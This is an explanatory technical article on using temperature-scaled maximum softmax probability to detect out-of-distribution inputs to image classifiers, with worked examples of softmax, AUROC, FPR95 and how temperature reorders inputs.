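# Temperature-scaled softmax confidence as a score for out-of-distribution inputs

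## Classifiers, softmax and inputs from outside the training distribution

Temperature-scaled softmax confidence is a score for judging whether an input to a classifier resembles the classifier's training data. A classifier sorts inputs, such as photographs, into a fixed list of classes, and most classifiers assign a probability to each class. The highest of these probabilities tends to be lower for unfamiliar inputs, so a low value can serve as a warning. The temperature is a positive number that divides the classifier's raw outputs before softmax converts them to probabilities. Changing the temperature never changes which class has the highest probability, but it can change which inputs score lowest, and so make the warning more or less reliable.

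Developers usually build and test classifiers on the "closed-world assumption" that every future input will come from the same source as the training data. This assumption often fails outside the laboratory. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, give the example of a traffic-sign detector that was developed for the European market and then encounters a Chinese sign. Out-of-distribution detection is the task of flagging such inputs so that a person or a fallback system can deal with them.

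### From an input to a list of probabilities

For each input, a classifier with K classes computes K numbers, one per class. These are the logits, written z_1 to z_K. A logit can be positive or negative and is not itself a probability. The softmax function turns the whole list into probabilities: it takes the exponential of every logit, which makes them all positive, and divides each by the total, which makes them sum to one. With temperature T the formula is

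p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

where p_i is the probability of class i and the sum runs over all K classes. Training normally uses T = 1, which leaves the logits as they are.

Suppose that a classifier has three classes, cat, dog and horse, and computes the logits 4, 2 and 1 for some photograph.

| | Cat | Dog | Horse | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | 4 | 2 | 1 | |
| exp(z), T = 1 | 54.60 | 7.39 | 2.72 | 64.71 |
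| Probability, T = 1 | 84.4% | 11.4% | 4.2% | 100% |
| exp(z/2), T = 2 | 7.39 | 2.72 | 1.65 | 11.76 |
| Probability, T = 2 | 62.9% | 23.1% | 14.0% | 100% |

Doubling the temperature lowers the probability of "cat" by more than twenty percentage points, but "cat" is still the most likely class. Changing the temperature never changes the ranking of the classes, because dividing a list of numbers by the same positive number preserves their order. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) also describes the two extremes. As T grows without limit, the probabilities all approach 1/K, and as T approaches zero, the probability of the leading class approaches 1 (if there is no tie).

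The ratio of two class probabilities is exp((z_i − z_j)/T), so at a given temperature it depends only on the gap between the two logits. In the example, "cat" is 7.39 times as probable as "dog" at T = 1 and 2.72 times as probable, the square root of 7.39, at T = 2. Temperature can therefore be applied directly to the probabilities at T = 1 by raising each one to the power 1/T and rescaling them to sum to one. As Mattei and Loureiro point out, this gives exactly the same result as starting from the logits, so it also works for someone who can see a classifier's probabilities but not its logits.

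### Why an unfamiliar input still receives a class

The same classifier will label a photograph of a bicycle "cat", "dog" or "horse". It has no "none of these" class, and the three probabilities must sum to one, so the largest is at least a third. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a food classifier to which people upload selfies. Without an extra check, the classifier labels every selfie as a kind of food.

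The classifier may give the bicycle a high probability for one class, rather than the roughly one third for each that would indicate uncertainty. Every training example belongs to one of the classes, so training never penalises a confident answer on anything else. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) adds that the softmax itself contributes, because the exponential grows so fast that a small addition to one logit can change the probabilities a great deal. In the paper, a classifier of handwritten digits gave random noise an average top probability of 91%.

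Softmax also discards information that might help identify out-of-distribution inputs. Its probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so logits of −6, −8 and −9 give the same 84.4% for "cat" as 4, 2 and 1 do. Low logits for every class could suggest that an input fits none of them, but the probabilities would not show this at any temperature.

### New classes, altered images, and degrees of distance

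An input is in-distribution (ID) if it comes from the distribution that produced the training data, and out-of-distribution (OOD) if it comes from another. This definition is too loose, because no two collections of photographs are quite alike and nearly everything would count as OOD. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark for comparing detectors, uses a stricter one. Roughly, a distribution is OOD if practically all of its probability lies in a region where the reference distribution has practically none. Both distributions are over pairs of an image and its correct label. A picture of a car is therefore OOD for a collection of animal pictures, because the pair "picture of a car, label car" never occurs there.

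The set of classes or the look of the images can change. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) treats these as separate axes. Semantic shift occurs when an input belongs to a new category, such as a bicycle shown to a system that has no bicycle class. In covariate shift, the categories stay the same but other features change, as when a system trained on daytime pictures has to recognise a dog at night.

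Researchers disagree on whether a detector should flag covariate shift. Zhang and colleagues count a blurry picture of a dog as in-distribution because it still shows a dog, so they expect the detector to accept it. Hodge and colleagues, who focus on safety, want to detect both covariate and semantic shift, because either can take a system outside the conditions for which its makers can vouch. The choice depends on the purpose of the flag. Flagging the blurry dog is a false alarm for someone looking for new classes, but it may help someone trying to prevent errors if blur makes the classifier unreliable. Most benchmarks concern semantic shift, so their OOD images show classes that the classifier did not learn.

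Three image collections supply most of the in-distribution data. CIFAR-10 has 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, six of animals and four of vehicles (Krizhevsky, *The CIFAR-10 dataset*). CIFAR-100 has the same number of images at the same size, but in 100 classes. ImageNet is much larger. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes the annual recognition contest based on it. Its most common version has 1,000 classes and about 1.28 million training images, according to Hugging Face's *imagenet 1k* dataset card.

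For a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, an image of a pickup truck is near-OOD, meaning that it closely resembles the training data but belongs to none of the classes. CIFAR-10 has classes for automobiles and big trucks, but its makers deliberately excluded pickups from both, while CIFAR-100 has a class for them. A handwritten digit is far-OOD because it differs plainly from every CIFAR-10 image in subject and in simple visual properties. Zhang and colleagues sort whole datasets in this way. For CIFAR-10, the near group contains CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, a set of small pictures of objects, and the far group contains digits, textures and scenes.

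The distinction between near and far datasets is less clear on ImageNet. Its 1,000 classes are so varied that there is no obvious way to say which other subjects are close to them, so Zhang and colleagues grouped datasets as near or far by how well existing detectors did on them. Because "far" there partly means "easy", it is no discovery that detectors do better on the far group. Test images can also overlap with the familiar data. Before using Tiny ImageNet as the out-of-distribution set for CIFAR-10, the benchmark's makers had to remove 1,203 images whose content overlapped with CIFAR. Otherwise, detectors would have been marked wrong for correctly accepting familiar content.

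### From a score to a detector

Any rule that assigns a number to each input can serve as a score. A score S and a threshold τ make a detector, which accepts an input x as in-distribution if S(x) is at least τ and otherwise rejects it as OOD. Raising the threshold catches more OOD inputs but also rejects more in-distribution ones. *How to train your ViT for OOD Detection* (2024), a study of image classifiers, follows the common practice of setting τ so that the detector accepts 95% of in-distribution inputs. Choosing τ this way requires no OOD examples, although evaluating the detector still requires them.

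A threshold that accepts 95% of familiar images rejects the other 5%, which can be a problem in practice. If one image in a thousand is OOD, the threshold rejects about 50 familiar images to catch at most one OOD image.

Suppose now that a detector gives 20 in-distribution images these scores:

0.99, 0.98, 0.97, 0.96, 0.95, 0.94, 0.93, 0.92, 0.91, 0.90, 0.88, 0.86, 0.84, 0.81, 0.78, 0.74, 0.69, 0.62, 0.55, 0.40

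and gives five OOD images the scores in the first column below.

| OOD score | ID scores above it (of 20) | Accepted at τ = 0.55? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.89 | 10 | yes |
| 0.72 | 16 | yes |
| 0.58 | 18 | yes |
| 0.45 | 19 | no |
| 0.35 | 20 | no |

AUROC is the probability that a random ID input gets a higher score than a random OOD input. There are 20 × 5 = 100 possible pairs, and the ID image has the higher score in 10 + 16 + 18 + 19 + 20 = 83 of them, so the AUROC is 83%. An uninformative score would have an AUROC of 50%, and a perfect one 100%. This probability equals the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which gives AUROC its name. The curve plots the share of ID inputs accepted against the share of OOD inputs accepted as the threshold varies.

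FPR95 is the share of OOD images that the detector accepts at a single threshold, the one at which it accepts 95% of the ID images, so lower is better. Here the detector must accept 19 of the 20 ID images, which puts τ at 0.55. Three of the five OOD images score at least 0.55, so FPR95 is 60%.

The same 25 scores give a respectable-sounding AUROC of 83% and a poor-sounding FPR95 of 60%. FPR95 depends heavily on the few ID images with the lowest scores. If the ID image at 0.55 had scored 0.60 instead, the threshold would rise to 0.60, the OOD image at 0.58 would no longer pass, and FPR95 would drop to 40%. AUROC would rise by only one point, to 84%. Real test sets have thousands of images, so a single score changes FPR95 much less, but the two measures can still rank a pair of detectors differently.

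Both measures depend only on the order of the scores, not on their values. Squaring every score in the example would leave both results unchanged, because the order stays the same and the threshold moves with the scores. A change of temperature therefore matters for a detector only if it changes the order of the inputs. The measures also don't depend on how rare OOD inputs are. Hendrycks and Gimpel warn that AUROC is not ideal when one group greatly outnumbers the other, and also report the area under the precision-recall curve, which does depend on the proportions.

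Published numbers need to be compared with care because papers differ on which group they call "positive". Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, make ID images positive, so their false positives are OOD images accepted as ID. Zhang and colleagues make OOD images positive and use a score that rises with unfamiliarity. AUROC is the same either way, because reversing both the scores and the groups doesn't change which pairs are ranked correctly. FPR95 does change, because with OOD positive it is the share of ID images wrongly rejected when the detector catches 95% of the OOD images. In the example, catching at least 95% of five OOD images means catching all five, including the one at 0.89, and this wrongly rejects 10 of the 20 ID images. FPR95 is therefore 50%, compared with 60% under the other convention. Becktor,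 Schöller and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Uncertainty Estimation for Classification of Maritime Objects*, found papers that cite one another but switch between the two conventions without clearly saying so.

From here on, a higher score means "more in-distribution", and FPR95 means the share of OOD inputs that a detector accepts when it accepts 95% of ID inputs.

### Calibration and held-out data

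Temperature first became popular in deep learning for purposes other than detection, including calibration. A classifier is calibrated if its predicted probabilities match its accuracy. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) give the example of 100 predictions made with a confidence of 0.8, of which about 80 should be correct. They measure miscalibration by grouping a classifier's predictions by confidence, finding the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averaging the gaps, weighted by group size. On CIFAR-100, they found that an old five-layer network was well calibrated, while a 110-layer network was more accurate but its average confidence was well above its accuracy.

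Such a check requires held-out data, meaning labelled examples from the same distribution as the training data that the network was not trained on. A network may fit its training examples almost perfectly, which would make its confidence on them look justified when it is not. Held-out examples are also used to choose settings such as the temperature, and the final test then needs a separate set. Zhang and colleagues, for instance, split the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10 into 1,000 for choosing settings and 9,000 for testing.

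A well-calibrated classifier can still be a poor detector of out-of-distribution inputs. For example, a program that returns "airplane, 10%" for every picture is perfectly calibrated on the CIFAR-10 test set, where a tenth of the images show airplanes, but it is useless as a detector because it gives every input the same score. Calibration measures whether the probabilities have the right values, while detection depends on their order. Calibration is also defined for a particular distribution. If an image comes from a new class, none of the classifier's possible answers is correct, so any probability above zero is too high, however well the classifier did on its held-out data.

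## The highest class probability as a detection score

The simplest score for an input x is the classifier's largest softmax probability at T = 1:

MSP(x) = max_i p_i(x)

The maximum softmax probability (MSP) is the highest class probability the classifier assigns to an input x, and the detector rejects x if its MSP is below a threshold τ. Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed the score in 2016 as a simple baseline that requires no retraining and no OOD examples. Liang and colleagues added temperature scaling a year later, and researchers still compare new detectors with the original score. *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (2026), a study of plant-disease classifiers, uses MSP as the reference score, negated so that higher values mean less familiar inputs.

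### Setting the threshold

Hendrycks and Gimpel reported AUROC, which does not require choosing a threshold, but anyone who deploys a detector has to choose one. To accept 95% of ID inputs, they can run the classifier on held-out ID inputs, which don't need labels, and set τ at the value that 95% of the MSPs reach. With 1,000 held-out images, τ is the 51st lowest MSP, which leaves 950 images at or above it. If τ is 0.62, the detector flags a bicycle whose top probability is 0.58 and accepts one whose top probability is 0.97.

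A threshold computed from training images would be too high, because networks tend to be more confident on those, and it would reject more than 5% of new ID images. Even with held-out data, the 95% acceptance rate is an estimate. With 1,000 images, its standard error is √(0.95 × 0.05 / 1,000), or about 0.7 percentage points, so the detector may well accept 94% or 96% of later ID inputs. The estimate also assumes that ID inputs do not change over time. A new camera that blurs its pictures slightly could lower the MSPs and cause more false alarms, even though no new class has appeared.

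A threshold fits only one classifier at one temperature. Raising T lowers every MSP (unless all the logits are equal), so a threshold chosen at T = 1 would reject too many inputs at T = 2. Converting scores to percentiles is one way to give a cut-off a stable meaning. *A Canary in the Neural Mine* (Shin and Kim, 2026) replaces each MSP with the share of correctly classified validation images whose MSP is no higher. For any classifier, a cut-off of 0.05 then rejects about 5% of the familiar inputs that it classifies correctly.

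When a classifier is so confident that the other classes together receive less than a few hundred-millionths of the probability, 32-bit arithmetic rounds the top probability to exactly 1. All such inputs then tie, and no threshold can separate them. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) reports the effect on a vision transformer, a type of image classifier, that the team had trained on CIFAR-10. Rounding errors occurred on 82% of the test images, and the AUROC for telling correct predictions from wrong ones was 85.9%, compared with 94.9% in 64-bit arithmetic. The paper recommends either using 64-bit arithmetic or dividing the logits by a temperature before the softmax, which shrinks the gaps between them so that fewer probabilities round to 1. In a comparison that uses 32-bit arithmetic, temperature scaling may therefore show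 a gain that higher precision would also have brought.

### The first experiments

Hendrycks and Gimpel trained image, text and speech classifiers, then mixed each one's test data with data from other sources. The table gives some of their results. The "Own errors" column gives the AUROC for separating a classifier's correct predictions from its wrong ones on familiar data, and the last column gives the average MSP on the OOD inputs.

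| Classifier trained on | Own errors, AUROC | OOD inputs | OOD, AUROC | Average MSP on OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 93% | Photographs of scenes | 95% | 72% |
| CIFAR-100 | 87% | Photographs of scenes | 91% | 56% |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 97% | Typeface letters | 85% | 92% |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 97% | Gaussian noise | 90% | 91% |
| 15 newsgroup topics | 89% | 5 held-out topics | 75% | 65% |
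| Newswire, part-of-speech tags | 96% | Tweets | 80% | 81% |
| Newswire, part-of-speech tags | 96% | Weblogs | 61% | 93% |

The scene photographs came from a collection of 397 kinds of places, few of which look much like a CIFAR-10 animal or vehicle. The newsgroup test was harder because the familiar and unfamiliar texts shared a format and style. A simple linear classifier was trained on 15 of the 20 discussion topics in one collection, and the other five served as OOD data. In the last two rows, a network labels each word of a sentence as a noun, a verb or one of 43 other types, and the detector classifies each word as coming from newswire or not. Weblogs are closer to newswire than tweets are, and on them the score performed only slightly better than chance (50%).

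In speech recognition, the score detected background noise in recordings with AUROCs of 98% to 100%, but only after Hendrycks and Gimpel left the logit for "blank" out of the softmax. The recogniser predicts "blank" with high confidence at most moments of any recording, which hid the difference between normal and abnormal speech.

The paper describes the in-distribution group once as all the test examples and once as only the correctly classified ones. The choice hardly matters for the digit classifier, which had an error rate of 1.7%. But the CIFAR-100 classifier misclassified 20.7% of its test images, and leaving out these mostly low-scoring images would raise its AUROC.

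### Misleading values, useful order

The digit classifier's highest class probability averages 91% on Gaussian noise, which is absurd as a statement of confidence and higher than its 86% average on the real digits it misclassifies. The AUROC for telling noise from digits is still 90%, because most real digits score even higher than the noise. For example, suppose three noise images score 0.96, 0.92 and 0.85, an average of 0.91, and three digits score 0.999, 0.995 and 0.97. Every digit scores above every noise image, so the AUROC is 100%.

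The central observation of the 2016 paper was that the maximum softmax probability (MSP) is a poor measure of confidence but still tends to be higher for familiar inputs than for unfamiliar ones. The average MSP on OOD inputs is therefore weak evidence, by itself, of how well a detector works. The CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 classifiers both gave Gaussian noise an average of 77%, but the first detected it with an AUROC of 97% and the second with 88%, probably because the CIFAR-100 classifier has a harder task and gives lower probabilities to familiar images. A fixed rule such as "reject anything under 90%" would behave very differently on the two, so each classifier needs a threshold based on its own held-out scores.

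### Why unfamiliar inputs tend to score lower

Training does not reward a classifier for low confidence on unfamiliar inputs, so it is not obvious why the order should be useful at all. Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu (2021), in *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty*, look for the answer in the last layer of the network. The earlier layers turn an image into a list of numbers called features, which can be treated as a vector h. The last layer has one weight vector w_i for each class, and, leaving aside small constant terms, the logit of class i is

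z_i = w_i · h = |w_i| |h| cos θ_i

where |h| is the length of the feature vector and θ_i is the angle between it and w_i. On a decision boundary, the two leading classes have equal logits. The MSP is low near a boundary and high far from one. To be caught at the usual threshold, an OOD input must therefore, roughly speaking, land closer to a boundary than 95% of the familiar inputs do.

Training makes this more likely by how it places the boundaries. Pearce and colleagues proved that, under simplifying assumptions, the training loss is lowest when the weight vectors have equal lengths and point as far apart as possible, with each class in a tight cluster around its own vector. For three classes, the vectors are 120 degrees apart. Trained networks come fairly close to this arrangement, although related classes such as dog breeds have somewhat similar vectors. The even spacing leaves a large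 uncertain region between the clusters. To test whether the spacing matters, Pearce and colleagues fixed the weight vectors of a small network in various positions and trained the rest of it on three digit classes, with clothing images as OOD inputs. Accuracy was about 99.5% in every case, but only the evenly spaced vectors and the freely trained ones gave a high AUROC.

A large uncertain region helps only if unfamiliar inputs fall into it, and here the features matter. The network learns features that distinguish its training classes and discards most other information. A handbag has few of the strokes that distinguish a 3 from an 8, so it tends to activate the features weakly, which makes h short. It may also activate them in an unusual combination, so that h doesn't point clearly towards any class. If the weight vectors are evenly spaced and all the losing classes have equal logits, both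 effects fit into one formula:

MSP = 1 / (1 + (K − 1) exp(−|h| (cos θ + 1/(K − 1))))

where θ is the angle to the winning class and the weight vectors have length 1. Take ten classes. A familiar input with |h| = 10 and cos θ = 0.9 has an MSP of 99.96%. Halving the length lowers it to 94.6%, and reducing cos θ to 0.5 as well lowers it to 70.2%. Halving |h| has the same effect on the probabilities as doubling the temperature, but it happens to one input at a time, and more often to unfamiliar ones.

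To check the filtering idea, Pearce and colleagues trained a network on digits reduced to 9 by 9 black-or-white pixels, then ran it on more than 100 million random patterns. The patterns with the highest MSPs were noisy but contained recognisable parts of digits.

*Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (Kang, Setlur and colleagues, 2023) later reached a similar conclusion by another route. It found that as inputs move away from the training data, a network's outputs drift towards the constant answer that would have minimised the training loss if the network could not see its inputs. For a classifier, this is the share of each class in the training data, or 10% each for CIFAR-10. The paper attributes the drift to signals that shrink from layer to layer, because later layers respond strongly only to a narrow range of feature patterns and unfamiliar inputs fit these patterns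 less well. The network's built-in constants then mostly determine the output, which comes close to the class shares.

Kang and colleagues saw this on eight datasets with images and text, except on adversarial inputs, which are deliberately altered to mislead the network. Most of their tests kept the same classes and changed the look of the images, for instance by adding noise or replacing photographs with sketches, so they are weaker evidence about new classes. The account also implies that the MSP works only if the constant answer is itself uncertain. If 90% of the training examples belong to one class, the constant answer has a top probability of 90%, and an input whose prediction drifts towards it will not look uncertain.

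Both explanations suggest that a network with better features should also be a better detector, and Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021) found evidence of this in *Open-Set Recognition*. Across small image benchmarks and three detection methods, including the MSP, accuracy on the known classes correlated at 0.95 with AUROC for detecting new ones. On ImageNet, with many kinds of network, the correlation was 0.88 for new classes similar to the known ones and 0.63 for dissimilar ones. Vaze and colleagues suggest that more accurate classifiers are better calibrated and so less confident when they are likely to be wrong. The correlation doesn't depend on this explanation, which is the weaker part of their case because Guo and colleagues had found a more accurate network to be worse calibrated than a less accurate one, and because good calibration doesn't guarantee good detection.

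The same geometry shows how the score fails. Pearce and colleagues trained networks on each of five small-image datasets and used the other four as OOD data. The MSP averaged an AUROC of 87.7%, and entropy, a measure of how evenly the probabilities are spread, averaged 88.4%. A third score, which estimated how common an input's features were among the training data, reached 92.6%. The researchers attribute the 4.2 points between entropy and this third score to unfamiliar inputs that lie away from the training clusters, in regions where the network is confident. They attribute the remaining 7.4 points, between the third score and 100%, to overlap, where familiar and unfamiliar inputs have the same features. The split is approximate because any flaw in the third score also counts as overlap.

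Inputs with identical features have identical logits, so no temperature can give them different scores. Features are most likely to overlap when a new class resembles a known one. *From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition* (Lang, 2024) calls the resulting confident mistakes the "familiarity trap".

### Catching mistakes and catching unfamiliar inputs

The MSP has two uses. Error detection, also called failure prediction, aims to reject inputs that the classifier gets wrong, while OOD detection aims to reject inputs from outside the training distribution. Both should reject an input from a new class, because every available label is wrong. But if the classifier mislabels an in-distribution image, an error detector should reject it and an OOD detector should accept it.

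The threshold also depends on the goal. The CIFAR-100 classifier mislabels 20.7% of familiar images. A threshold that accepts 95 of every 100 familiar images rejects only five, so even with a perfect ranking, at least 16% of the accepted images would still have the wrong label.

A low MSP shows that an input confuses the classifier, but unfamiliar inputs do not always confuse it. In the table of early results, the newswire tagger's score detected the tagger's own errors very well (96%) but recognised weblogs poorly (61%). Hendrycks and Gimpel found the same pattern in a second speech experiment. Background noise raised the error rate of a different recogniser only from 29.7% to 30.4%, and the MSP detected abnormal recordings with an average AUROC of 80%. An extra module that they trained to tell clean recordings from artificially noisy ones reached 97%.

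Jaeger and colleagues tested both uses together, because the usual reason for OOD detection is to avoid wrong answers. They trained classifiers on six image datasets and compared the MSP with methods from several research fields on familiar images, corrupted images, new subtypes of known classes and entirely new classes. They measured the error rate among accepted inputs, averaged over all thresholds, and counted every accepted image of a new class as an error. The table gives this error rate for networks trained on CIFAR-100, where lower is better. The maximum logit is the largest z_i without the softmax, and the Mahalanobis distance measures how far an input's features are from the nearest class average.

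| Test inputs | Convolutional network: MSP | Convolutional network: maximum logit | Vision transformer: MSP | Vision transformer: Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar images | 7.0% | 8.8% | 1.4% | 2.1% |
| Corrupted images | 28.9% | 31.2% | 6.9% | 8.3% |
| New classes, CIFAR-10 | 31.2% | 31.8% | 23.8% | 21.9% |
| New classes, Tiny ImageNet | 32.1% | 27.0% | 25.5% | 22.2% |
| New classes, house numbers | 53.3% | 54.4% | 45.6% | 47.0% |

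Across all six datasets, the MSP, or a version averaged over several randomised runs of the network, was best or close to best on everything except new classes. The specialised OOD methods had their clearest successes on far-OOD classes, though the house numbers were an exception. (Jaeger and colleagues count Tiny ImageNet as far from CIFAR, whereas Zhang and colleagues count it as near.) The MSP is therefore a good choice for a developer who mainly expects blurry or unusual pictures of known classes, but one who expects new kinds of object has some reason to consider other methods.

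The result for errors also holds for newer networks. In October 2026, Shin and Kim compared 20 scores on ImageNet classifiers, using corrupted images, artistic renditions and unusually difficult photographs, all of known classes. For a vision transformer, the MSP separated correct from wrong predictions with an average AUROC of 85.4%, compared with 80.2% for the maximum logit and 49.4%, no better than chance, for distance to the nearest training examples, a popular OOD score. Their own method, which combines the MSP with a measure of how typical an input's features are for the predicted class, improved on the MSP by less than 0.1 points on this network and by 0.9 points on a weaker one.

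One score struggles to detect both misclassifications and OOD inputs, so a detector can use two. In *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, Li, Sha and colleagues (2026) accept a prediction only if an OOD score passes one threshold and a confidence score such as the MSP passes another. One of their measures picks the best pair of thresholds after the fact, so two scores can never do worse on it than one. Adding a separate OOD score to the MSP helped substantially with far-OOD inputs but little with near-OOD inputs.

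## How temperature changes the order of inputs

Changing the temperature never changes which class an input receives. With three or more classes, though, one input's MSP can be higher than another's at one temperature and lower at another, which can change the detector's AUROC and FPR95. With two classes, the order of inputs by MSP stays the same, so neither metric changes.

The effect is easier to see if the formula uses gaps instead of logits. Let g_j be the largest logit minus the logit of class j, for each of the K − 1 losing classes. Dividing the top and bottom of the softmax fraction by the winner's exponential gives

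MSP(x; T) = 1 / (1 + R), with R = Σ_j exp(−g_j / T)

where the sum runs over the losing classes only. A higher MSP means a smaller R, so comparing two inputs comes down to comparing their values of R.

### When temperature cannot matter

With two classes, the score is 1 / (1 + exp(−g/T)), where g is the gap between the larger and smaller logits. At every temperature, an input with a larger gap scores higher, so AUROC does not depend on T. Neither does FPR95, if the threshold is reset for each temperature. Tuning T therefore won't improve either metric for a medical classifier that distinguishes only "disease" from "no disease", and any difference that appears comes from rounding.

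The same holds with more classes if all the losing logits are equal, as in the formula above from Pearce and colleagues' geometry. R is then (K − 1) exp(−g/T), which again depends on one gap. Temperature can reorder inputs in real networks only because their losing logits are unequal.

Some pairs of inputs keep the same order at every temperature. If each input's gaps are sorted from smallest to largest, and every gap of one input is at least as large as the matching gap of the other, then every term in the first input's R is no larger than the matching term in the other's, and its confidence is never lower at any temperature. The order can change only if one input has larger gaps than the other at some positions and smaller gaps at others.

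*What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025), a paper on classifiers that abstain when unsure, shows that two inputs can swap places only at a temperature where their values of R are equal. In its three-class example, one input has higher confidence than the other at T = 1 (0.576 to 0.512) but lower confidence at T = 3 (0.411 to 0.428). Few pairs tie at any one temperature, but many may tie and swap places somewhere between T = 1 and T = 1,000. It therefore doesn't follow that temperature matters only for a "vanishingly small subset" of inputs, as the paper concludes.

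### The two limits

At very low temperatures, the order follows the gap between the top two logits. Call this smallest gap g_min. R contains the term exp(−g_min/T), and none of its K − 1 terms is larger, so

exp(−g_min/T) ≤ R ≤ (K − 1) exp(−g_min/T)

Taking logarithms and multiplying by −T turns this into

g_min − T ln(K − 1) ≤ −T ln R ≤ g_min

As T approaches 0, the upper and lower bounds on −T ln R converge to g_min, the gap between the top two logits. Because −T ln R ranks inputs exactly as the MSP does, the MSP ranking approaches a ranking by this gap. The bounds also give a rough idea of how low T needs to be, since an input must score higher than another if its gap is larger by more than T ln(K − 1). At T = 1 that margin is 2.2 for ten classes and 6.9 for 1,000, so with few classes the ordinary MSP ranking is already fairly close to a ranking by the top-two gap.

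At very high temperatures, the order follows the mean logit gap. When g/T is small, exp(−g/T) is close to 1 − g/T, and therefore

R ≈ (K − 1) − (1/T) Σ_j g_j

Only the sum of the gaps differs between inputs, and dividing it by K − 1 gives the mean logit gap. This mean equals K/(K − 1) times the difference between the largest logit and the average of all the logits. If the average logit were the same for every input, the mean logit gap would therefore put inputs in the same order as the maximum logit.

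Between the limits, temperature controls the weight of each losing class. A small increase in g_j lowers R in proportion to exp(−g_j/T), so classes closer to the winner have more weight. At T = 1, a class 2 logits behind the winner has 403 times the weight of a class 8 logits behind. At T = 10 the ratio is 1.8, and at T = 1,000 the two weights are almost equal.

In the low-temperature limit, the score ranks inputs by the gap between their top two logits. Liang, Peng and Sun (2024), in *Selective Classification Under Distribution Shifts*, note that researchers have long used this gap as a confidence score with support vector machines, an earlier type of classifier. They criticise softmax scores for their sensitivity to the scale of the logits and propose scores based on margins between the raw logits instead. Temperature cannot reorder inputs ranked by the top-two gap or by the maximum logit,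 because it divides every score by the same number. *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator* (2023) therefore omits temperature for both scores. Scale can change the order of inputs ranked by the MSP, and there is no particular reason for T = 1 to be the right temperature for detection, since it only keeps the scale the logits had after training.

### A worked example

Suppose a five-class network gives input A the logits (8, 6, 0, 0, 0) and input B the logits (3.5, 0, 0, 0, 0). The gaps between the largest logit and each of the others are 2, 8, 8 and 8 for A, and all 3.5 for B. B has the larger gap between its top two logits (3.5 against 2), but A has the larger mean gap (6.5 against 3.5).

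| Temperature | MSP of A | MSP of B | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.982 | 0.996 | B |
| 1 | 0.880 | 0.892 | B |
| 2 | 0.703 | 0.590 | A |
| 10 | 0.316 | 0.262 | A |
| 1,000 | 0.20104 | 0.20056 | A |

The two inputs have equal scores at about T = 1.09. Below that temperature, A scores lower because it has a strong second candidate. Above it, A's three very unlikely classes have more effect on the score, and A scores higher.

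The swap improves the ranking if A is familiar and B is unfamiliar. For example, if A is a familiar picture of a dog that looks somewhat like a cat, and B is an unfamiliar object, raising the temperature increases AUROC on this pair from 0% to 100%. If A is the unfamiliar input and B the familiar one, the same swap reduces AUROC from 100% to 0%. The softmax formula doesn't determine which case is more common, so an argument for high or low temperatures needs evidence about the logits that familiar and unfamiliar inputs produce.

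With four or more classes, two inputs can swap order twice as the temperature rises, so checking only the two temperature limits is not enough. For example, suppose the first input has logits (5, 4, 1.5, 1.5) and the second has (5, 3.4, 3.4, 0). The second has the higher confidence at T = 1 (0.709 to 0.700), the first at T = 2 (0.512 to 0.505), and the second again at T = 20 (0.2759 to 0.2755). A detector's AUROC may therefore peak or dip at an intermediate temperature.

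### Why a high temperature helped

Liang, Li and Srikant found that detection with networks trained on CIFAR-10 improved as T rose and hardly changed once T exceeded about 100. (Their full detector, ODIN, also alters the image slightly before scoring it.) To explain the improvement they defined two averages over the losing classes:

U1 = (1/(K − 1)) Σ_j g_j

U2 = (1/(K − 1)) Σ_j g_j²

U1 is the mean logit gap. Keeping one more term in the expansion of the exponential gives

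MSP ≈ 1 / (K − (K − 1) [U1/T − U2/(2T²)])

The paper simplifies this to a score proportional to (U1 − U2/(2T))/T, though the approximate score increases with that expression rather than being strictly proportional to it. A larger U1 raises the score and a larger U2 lowers it, but U2 has less influence as T grows.

U2 equals the square of U1 plus the variance of the gaps. Among inputs with the same mean gap, U2 therefore measures how unevenly the non-maximum logits are spread, and a more uneven spread lowers the score at moderate temperatures.

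Liang, Li and Srikant measured U1 and U2 on a DenseNet, a type of image classifier, trained on CIFAR-10. Familiar images tended to have a larger U1, which helps detection. But among images with similar U1, the familiar ones also had a larger U2, which hinders detection. Raising the temperature reduces U2's influence on the score relative to U1's.

They attribute the difference in U2 to the resemblance between some of the classes. For a picture of a dog, the network's "cat" logit was close behind "dog", while the logits for vehicles were far below. A picture from Tiny ImageNet also produced one large logit, but its other logits were close together. In the worked example, A corresponds to the familiar picture of a dog and B to the unfamiliar picture from Tiny ImageNet.

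Results from a different network support the part about U1. Liang, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, report average logits for a ResNet-50, another common image classifier, trained on CIFAR-10. On familiar images, the largest logit averaged 9.02 and the rest −0.12, a mean gap of 9.1. The gap fell to 7.3 on CIFAR-100 images and 4.7 on house numbers. The drop is large for the far-OOD house numbers and smaller for the near-OOD CIFAR-100 images, but these averages don't show how much the gaps for individual images overlap.

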